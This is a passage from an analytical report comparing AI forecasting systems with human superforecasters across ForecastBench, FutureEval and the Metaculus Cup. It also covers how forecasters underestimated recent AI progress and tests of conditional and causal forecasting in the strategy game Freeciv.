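| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, meaning that evenly matched teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The interval in the table follows from that p-value.

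The spring interval includes both a Pro lead of almost five points and a bot lead of two, so the result doesn't show that the teams are equal. The 0.935 figure also doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are. Metaculus warns readers not to call the spring result a tie.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal, because the results varied more from question to question and the interval is wider. To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, an organiser would have to decide in advance the largest gap that doesn't matter and ask enough questions for the whole interval to fall within that limit. With a limit of three points, neither 2026 season would pass, and a season as variable as the summer would need four or five times as many questions.

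The bots' improvement is much more certain than their equality with human forecasters. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 lies entirely below the one for spring 2026, so the bots closed most of a large gap in less than a year.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were close because the bots won by larger margins when they won. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. In summer Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten. Bots do better when combined, and the best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, worse than the bot team did. But including weak bots lowers a team's score. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, so a ministry that averaged whatever AI forecasts it could buy would do much worse than one that checked their records first.

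### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs an open competition, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second and Preseen's AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot called laertes led and bots held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville, who reports those standings, considers the Cups more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the Cup and ForecastBench to support his claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. He limits the claim to traditional questions, not forecasts of a policy's effects.

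A bot's overall rank in the Cup can overstate its skill, because most entrants skip many of the questions. In the spring, one of Metaculus's own bots, a language model with a news search and a fixed prompt, came 33rd out of 1,130. Metaculus's synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### Were the superforecasters at their best?

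The most persistent critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's original tournament team. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench compares AI systems that improve every few months with people who last competed in 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally debate their forecasts with one another and revise them.

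The lack of teamwork and revision is the more serious complaint, because both helped the superforecasters earn their record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that ForecastBench had about eight forecasters per question, while the company's smallest commissions use at least 16. So the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do when a client pays for the full service.

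A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite objection, that the institute was comparing single models with the median forecast of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it matters less for Cassi, whose system pools several models.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because many of them require judgement about novel events. Two examples it gave were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment replies that anyone can answer these with a sports database and climate records, and that its clients ask about situations with little data. It also worries that developers can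 practise on dataset questions because they now know the templates and sources, which the superforecasters of 2024 could not do.

The institute had conceded several of these points in its July announcement. It wrote that the human baseline dated from 2024, that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time", and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round and new dataset questions for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that the institute was gathering more human forecasts. Good Judgment expects another round on the same design to update the baseline without fixing the flaws. That seems too harsh, because having people and current AI systems answer the same questions would allow a direct comparison without the long series of statistical steps, even if the people still worked alone.

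FutureEval already avoids the stale baseline. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited FutureEval in support of human forecasters, quoting Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That statement fairly described the first half of 2025, but not either season in 2026.

### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives its tournament entrants the market price for each market question. Markets are fairly accurate, so a model that copies these prices looks like a good forecaster even though it adds nothing to them. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price it was given on 26 of 122 questions.

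Dominus calculated that an entry that copied the price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the market half of the index in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than 70.9.

The analysis also tested whether each of 527 forecasters, including the superforecaster median, differed from the market by more than luck would explain. With 527 tests, a few forecasters would appear to beat the market by chance, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 forecasters were worse than the market and none was reliably better. The test is slightly harsh on forecasters because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt, though entrants with web search could have looked up the newer price.

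Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Tested alone, each would have had a statistically significant result, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus thinks it is fair to test them separately because other people had named them before the analysis began. This is convincing for the superforecasters, but Cassi attracted attention because it had topped the market rankings, and the test used much of the same data, so its p-value is probably too low.

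The institute itself had disclosed the copying, and it scores entrants against the market because a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it. It also kept a separate leaderboard for models that were not given market prices. Models without prices or tools improved faster on market questions, by 0.036 Brier points a year compared with 0.015 for those on the main leaderboard, so copying can't explain their progress. But they started from a low level. Dominus found that the benchmark's own models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price but only 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

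Copying market prices can't fully explain the AI systems' success, because in May 2026 they matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, which have no market price. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters still scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market.

When a prediction market covers a government's question, officials can read the price for free, and most of these AI systems would not improve on it. A health minister who wants to know the risk of a hospital closing has no such market, and an AI system's good score on market questions is weak evidence of how well it would forecast without a market price. Results on dataset questions and FutureEval are better evidence, although FutureEval bots can still search for prices on similar questions elsewhere.

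### Forecasting the past

Developers often test new versions of their systems by backtesting, which means scoring them on past questions whose answers are already known. This lets developers find out whether a new version is better without waiting months. The danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system.

Leakage can happen because the model learned the outcome in training, or because its search tool returns something written or edited after the forecast date. Suppose a system is asked to forecast an election as of 1 March. A search restricted to pages published before that date might return a candidate's biography that someone updated in April with the words "the president-elect". Even a page that never mentions the result can reveal it if the search engine ranks the page highly because of what happened afterwards. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical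 report on a system that chooses its own searches, calls the problem foreknowledge bias and describes enforcing the cutoff date as surprisingly hard. The system's developers built software to detect violations and created a live benchmark.

Information leaked into a backtest almost always makes the system look better, so a good backtest score is weak evidence of skill unless the system also does well in a live contest. ForecastBench and FutureEval use only questions about events that have not yet happened. However, nobody can rerun a live contest under the same conditions, because the web has changed by the time the outcomes are known.

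A backtest can still be informative when the AI does badly. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to prevent leakage. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system did as well as the market but no better, and by its own explanation, one forecast relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Leakage would have helped the system, so it can't explain why the system failed to beat the market.

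Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they held at 100% for a rate cut while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but this is only one meeting, and the company chose it. A 100% forecast will also always look better than a 92% forecast when the event happens.

### Is there a ceiling?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims for AI, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple software. In their view, much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible. A machine can beat people at chess by calculating further ahead, but more intelligence won't help forecast an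 election if the result depends on events that leave no trace beforehand.

The expected Brier score makes the argument more precise. It equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast and p is the chance of the event given everything that anyone could find out in time. Skill can reduce the first term to zero but can't reduce the second. Nobody knows p for a real election, so the disagreement is about how much of the superforecasters' remaining error belongs to each term.

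ForecastBench's index doesn't show how much room superforecasters have to improve, even though their score of 68.9 is well below 100. If every question had a true chance of either 10% or 90%, an ideal forecaster who knew which would have an average Brier score of 0.09 and, before any adjustment for difficulty, an index of 70. The superforecasters would then have almost no room for improvement. They would have plenty if most of the questions were more predictable than that.

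The trend so far fits both views. The bots were 20 points behind the Pros in the second quarter of 2025, around the time the essay appeared, and about level with them a year later. We would see this curve whether the bots were approaching a ceiling at the level of trained people or were about to overtake them. The change from spring to summer 2026 was only one point, far too small to show which is happening.

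The contests also cover much more than geopolitics. In spring 2026 the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions. Questions about elections and wars are usually yes-or-no, so the overall score may slightly overstate the bots' skill at geopolitics. Metaculus advises against relying much on this breakdown because there were only 63 yes-or-no questions and 21 continuous numerical ones.

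Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about accuracy, AI forecasts could be worth having because they are cheaper and faster than human ones. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks per problem. A minister who couldn't justify that expense and delay for a routine decision might well ask an AI.

Their prediction would be wrong if bots led teams of Pros by, say, ten points on geopolitical questions over several seasons. It would look stronger if the gap stayed near zero for years while the models kept improving at other tasks. A true lead of only three points could easily go undetected in a season of a hundred questions. The human benchmark may also change, because the best human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis, as de Neufville notes.

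## How forecasters misjudged the speed of AI progress

Leaders in the AI transition will want forecasts of AI progress above all, but skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its speed. They gave low odds to AI reaching gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025 and to AI solving one of the field's most famous open problems in 2026, and both happened. However, some people who foresaw the technical progress misjudged its political effects, usually by overestimating them.

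### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The participants stopped updating their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

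By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute checked the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
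| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A year after the first gold-standard result, several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of AI predictions.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against the superforecasters' forecast of 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. So the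 experts may have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about their own fields in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

### A prize problem in mathematics

The institute now surveys a standing group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. One of their median forecasts is that AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

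One question in the LEAP panel's survey (LEAP, 2025) was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The survey asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at about 20% by 2030, and the median expert put it at 60% by 2040.

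On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he credits with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that maintain the checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

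Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI researchers had been even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve such a problem in about 2054.

The panel's question also shows how a forecast can score well and still mislead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2% for 2027. A problem counts as solved when the Clay Institute says so, and its rules require two years to pass after publication, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. The answer for 2027 is very likely to be no, because the Clay Institute has yet to recognise the Riemann proof, which also lacks a full exposition that people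 can read, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). That would give Mayland a Brier score of 0.0004 on the question, which is almost perfect. But a science minister who read "2%" as the chance that AI would be capable of such work by 2027 would have been badly wrong in little more than a year.

Mayland's forecast for 2030, when the two-year rule matters less, was 40%, twice the panel's median. The main reason was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland considered whether this was hype and gave it some weight. Hassabis's estimate of mid-2026 was a few months early, and other companies' models solved one first.

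### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, researchers and company leaders with what happened over 18 months. Todd writes about AI and sits on the panel. In March 2025, he had published an article arguing that AI as capable as people might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. By his own count, three or four of the article's numbers turned out too low and about three were on track.

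| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
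| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were much more accurate than average, so most of the panel did worse. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

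Todd's method somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. We can tell that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low as soon as AI passes it, but we can't tell that it was too high until the year is over. A scorecard drawn up in October can therefore count some of the underestimates for that date but none of the overestimates. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 looks too high, but it hadn't yet failed when he wrote. This bias can't explain all of the underestimation, because AI was also ahead of forecasts whose deadlines had passed, such as the one for the share of work tasks at the end of 2025.

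### Is there anything to explain?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere break down, but he reports that some experts see no problem. One reasonable argument for their view is that there are few independent questions by which to judge the forecasts.

Take the four AI results from the 2022 tournament. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four happening was

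0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' probabilities imply about 1 in 500. No one who saw those figures would blame bad luck. But the four results were not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, and that one development raised all four scores. At the other extreme, if the results were so closely linked that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the rest, the chance of all four would be that of the gold alone, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. An event with a probability of 8.6% happens about one time in twelve. The experts' record on these questions could be a single ordinary miss that shows up four times.

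The 5% forecast for the Millennium Problem is weak evidence of misjudgment by itself, because one in twenty of the events to which well-calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance should happen.

Other forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median predictions with that year's results. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss among the capability tests was in cybersecurity, where AI scored 20 points higher than the median. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and finds their timing about right overall. If forecasters had a fixed tendency to underestimate AI, it should have shown up in that survey too.

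This shows that forecasters do not always underestimate AI. It does not excuse their record over the past two years, because the panel made its forecasts in 2025, knowing how the 2022 tournament was turning out, and those forecasts were still too low on most of the measures Todd lists.

### Habit, bad timing or the wrong ruler

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which favours the status quo. This works well on most subjects. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur.

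The Millennium question is a rough test of how far the habit explains the misses. Mayland estimates that the seven problems have been around for about a century on average, and one has been solved. That is one solution in about 700 problem-years, so the chance that one of the remaining six is solved in a given year is about 6/700, or 0.9%, and in half a year about 0.4%. The forecasters who said 5% in the summer of 2026 were more than ten times above the half-year figure. They had clearly noticed that AI was changing mathematics, but they didn't raise their estimates enough. By then, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions.

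A general preference for the status quo also poorly explains the climate forecasts, in which the same superforecasters expected far more change than occurred.

Todd blames timing for many of his own errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued. If he is right about the cause, forecasts should improve once forecasters accept the new pace, and Todd says his did after the end of 2025. But the 5% forecast came half a year after that, so if timing was the problem, the best forecasters were slow to adjust.

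His other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who saw the first rise and expects the same two-point gain from 10% will predict 12% instead of 20%.

Simple trend lines have a good record here. The tournament forecasters' answers, even when the institute combined them, did not clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend. The straight line that Bastani and colleagues drew through the ForecastBench scores missed the date of parity by only about four months. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for AI to beat that benchmark, while the experts gave 2030 and the public 2033. Beating is a stricter standard than matching, so these dates could still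 prove right, but the public's 2033 looks very late. Superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups, which counts against the idea that they are always the most conservative about AI.

Extending a trend still takes judgement, because the forecaster has to choose its starting point and scale. Epoch AI lists FrontierMath scores of 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% after it, both from around the start of 2025, and 40.7% at the end of that year. A forecaster might assume that the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor each year. If the trend starts at 2%, the odds grew about 34-fold in 2025, and nine more months at that rate would give a score of 91% in September 2026. If it starts at 24%, the odds only about doubled, and the same method gives 55%. The actual score was 94%.

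### Right about the technology, wrong about the politics

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by taking such graphs seriously, and that this method won't help forecast politics, geopolitics or culture. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote at a weekend workshop in 2021.

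By Nardo's account, Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover the cost of $100 million training runs. He wrongly expected a great surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet split into ideological blocs, one of them run by a Christian coalition. Kokotajlo has since said that the propaganda did appear, though on a smaller scale than he feared, and that he was probably just wrong about persuasion.

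*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has a similar record so far. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. But in the scenario, China centralizes control of its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

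The examples support Nardo, but less strongly than the two lists suggest. A story doesn't give probabilities, so if Kokotajlo thought a Christian internet had a 10% chance and included it because it was vivid, we learn little about his judgement from the fact that it didn't happen. The political claims were also stranger than the technical ones, and strange claims usually turn out wrong. One of the correct predictions, that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would shape what they say, is at least partly about culture.

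Economic forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, though an aggressive scenario, was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was at about $65 billion. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

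In his mistaken political forecasts, Kokotajlo consistently expected AI to change public life sooner than it did, whereas the panel underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. An adviser who corrected for past underestimates by speeding up every forecast about AI would make the political ones less accurate.

### Whom to ask

A minister who wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years should start with trend lines, drawn from more than one starting point, and then ask people who work closely with the technology. It is harder to decide whether to listen to company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, counts four of their five predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's verdict is more favourable, partly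 because Todd treats a prediction that comes true a year late as slightly too early, while the website counts it as a miss. That difference is likely to matter more to a minister deciding when to spend money than to one deciding whether to prepare.

Whether leaders rely on experts or superforecasters can change a decision even when both groups think an event is unlikely. Suppose a government in 2022 had decided to prepare for any AI capability with a probability above 5%. If the forecasts for a capability had matched those for the Olympiad gold, the government would have started preparing if it relied on the experts' 8.6% but not if it relied on the superforecasters' 2.3%.

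Superforecasters also disagree with one another about AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that Samotsvety, his own group of successful forecasters, was relatively bullish about AI, while the group that the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its survey was more bearish. A government that hires one team gets that team's leaning as well as its skill. Picking whoever was most accurate in the short run wouldn't solve this for the gravest questions, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

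AI forecasters have so far misjudged AI progress in the same way as human forecasters. One plausible reason is that developers train and test them largely on questions about elections, sport and economic statistics, where sudden change is rare. A ministry choosing a model should therefore ask the seller for the model's scores on AI questions alone and the score a simple trend line would have earned on the same questions, since a high ForecastBench ranking doesn't provide this comparison.

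Many questions leaders face combine technology and politics. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, set these estimates aside, partly because AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But a treaty between rival governments depends mainly on politics, where the experts' advantage is doubtful.

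It may help to split the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI soon becomes alarming enough to frighten both governments, a 15% chance of a treaty if it does, and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is

0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02

If AI experts put the first figure at 40% and the minister keeps the forecaster's two political estimates, the estimated probability of the treaty rises to about 6%, which is still low but three times the forecaster's estimate.

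## Forecasting what a policy would cause and events decades away

A president considering a treaty with a rival power wants to know what signing it would change, perhaps over decades. AI forecasters' track records come from questions about what will happen, mostly within months. A good record on those questions is weak evidence that they can answer hers, because a forecast of what follows a decision can be accurate and still mislead her about what the decision causes.

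### From "what will happen" to "what would this cause"

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event, such as an economic slump next year. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the slump if something else happens, such as Democrats winning the American congressional elections. A causal forecast estimates how much their victory would change the probability of the slump.

Alexander uses the election to show how much a conditional forecast can differ from a causal one. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. Tariffs and a war with Iran might raise prices before the election, make the Republican president unpopular and help the Democrats win. The economy could then still be bad in 2027. The correct answer is therefore yes, even if the Democrats do no harm.

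The table below makes this concrete with invented numbers. It covers 1,000 possible futures in which the winner has no effect on the economy.

| Economy in 2026 | Winner | Futures | Slumps in 2027 | Chance of a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Democrats | 320 | 192 | 60% |
| Bad | Republicans | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Good | Democrats | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Good | Republicans | 420 | 42 | 10% |
| Either | Democrats | 500 | 210 | 42% |
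| Either | Republicans | 500 | 90 | 18% |

A perfect forecaster would say 42% if the Democrats win and 18% if the Republicans win. The 24-point gap arises because 320 of the 500 Democratic victories followed a bad economy, compared with 80 of the 500 Republican ones. The winner makes no difference in either a bad economy or a good one, so a voter would be wrong to read the gap as the damage Democrats do.

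To correct for this, the forecaster compares the parties within each kind of economy, then weights the results by how common each kind is. The economy is bad in 400 of the 1,000 futures, so the chance of a slump is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

whichever party wins, and the effect of the election is zero. Statisticians write this quantity as P(slump | do(Democrats win)), where "do" means that someone sets the result instead of merely observing it.

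A conditional forecast can even get the direction of an effect wrong. If the Democrats lowered the risk of a slump by five percentage points in both kinds of economy, a slump would still follow 37% of their victories, about twice the Republican rate.

The health minister with the £200 million security programme could make the same mistake. Governments tend to spend on security after the threat has grown. When she asks an AI adviser about closures "if the government funds the programme", it may treat the funding as a sign that intelligence points to a greater threat, and raise its estimate. She might then conclude that the programme attracts attacks.

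### A thousand branches

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. A forecaster can add conditions for the earlier economy, the war and anything else that might affect both the election and the slump. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would be a huge amount of work for people but would only somewhat raise the bill for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. In July he had suggested just telling the AI to answer the causal question, but the researchers weren't enthusiastic.

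The method depends on choosing the right variables. If the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy, part of the false gap remains. Adding the wrong variable can also hide a real effect. For example, if a Democratic victory would cause a slump by frightening businesses, a forecaster who compared only futures with the same level of business confidence would miss the harm she was trying to measure.

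FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, says that a conditional forecast by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was "worse than useless" to a decision-maker because it relied on correlation and users might not notice. The company was promoting its own fix, but the complaint matches the election example. FutureSearch also lists older remedies, including randomising. The minister could choose at random which half of the hospitals get the security money first. Comparing the two halves would give her a fair estimate of the programme's effect and a way to score her adviser's prediction of it. A president deciding on a treaty could not use this method.

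The probabilities in all those branches must also be consistent with one another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, point out that AI systems usually answer each question separately and often break basic rules of probability. A system might give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least five points than of winning by at least one. They trained a model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and reconcile its answers. On ForecastBench questions, this removed 82% to 90% of the measured inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But they say that cost and running time keep them from applying it to large sets of related forecasts, and a causal estimate with ten variables would need such a set.

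Small errors matter more here than in a plain forecast, because a policy's effect is the difference between two probabilities. If each is typically off by three points and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

which is enough to swamp a real effect of four points. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to its product, describes forecasting both branches together so that they don't drift apart. This should help, since an error that appears in both branches cancels out.

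### Replaying a strategy game

Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did markedly worse than on plain ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question means. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the experts he spoke to expect this to improve gradually. They think AI still trails the top superforecasters on such questions, but they wouldn't guess whether it beats the average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

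That benchmark can score a real-world conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. Even then, it can't score a causal forecast, so the institute has turned to Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. In the game, computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade, do research and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from both versions.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop each game at turn 60, give the AI a written report and ask it about later turns. In two pilot experiments, they edited the saved game by either turning one civilisation into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. On average, nine models forecast the edited games slightly better when they knew about the change.

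In a separate and less encouraging check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was almost the same with a condition that changed nothing (0.165) as without it (0.169). With the real change to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change itself and not just to the word "if". It also means that a model can respond to a condition and forecast much worse as a result. The researchers describe their causal experiments as demonstrations.

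Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test in October 2026, with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They made eleven kinds of edit and measured how well each model predicted the size of the effects:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the true effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 points and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5.

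In the main setting, where the models saw reports on every civilisation, all eleven scored below zero. Opus 5 came closest, at −0.08, while Sol scored −0.60. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but their overall errors would have been smaller if they had predicted no effect. Even when they got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the true size. They also reacted about as strongly to dummy edits with little or no impact as to real ones. Knowledge of the game helped Sol, whose score rose to 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of rules and patterns from other games. Luck in the game limits the achievable score to about 0.39.

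The same researchers had four models advise another AI that was playing the game. Kimi K3, the best of the four at plain forecasts, gave advice that left the player 0.66 points worse off than when it reviewed its own plan. Advice from Sol and Opus 5 gained it 1.40 and 1.28 points. These are rough estimates from 36 games, but they are a reason not to choose an adviser by its forecasting rank alone. In one game, the player treated a conditional probability of losing as a certainty. Opus 5 corrected the mistake and told it to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered.

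### What a game can show about policy

Alexander argues that forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting Freeciv, but that the gap between plain, conditional and causal forecasts needn't be different. That is doubtful because the researchers impose each change and tell the model about it, so no civilisation became a republic because its economy was already failing. The experiments test whether a model knows what a change does, but they leave out the trap in the election example. Lee and colleagues describe another set of questions that could test for that trap, based on events that occur together naturally across many games, but they had not released it by June 2026.

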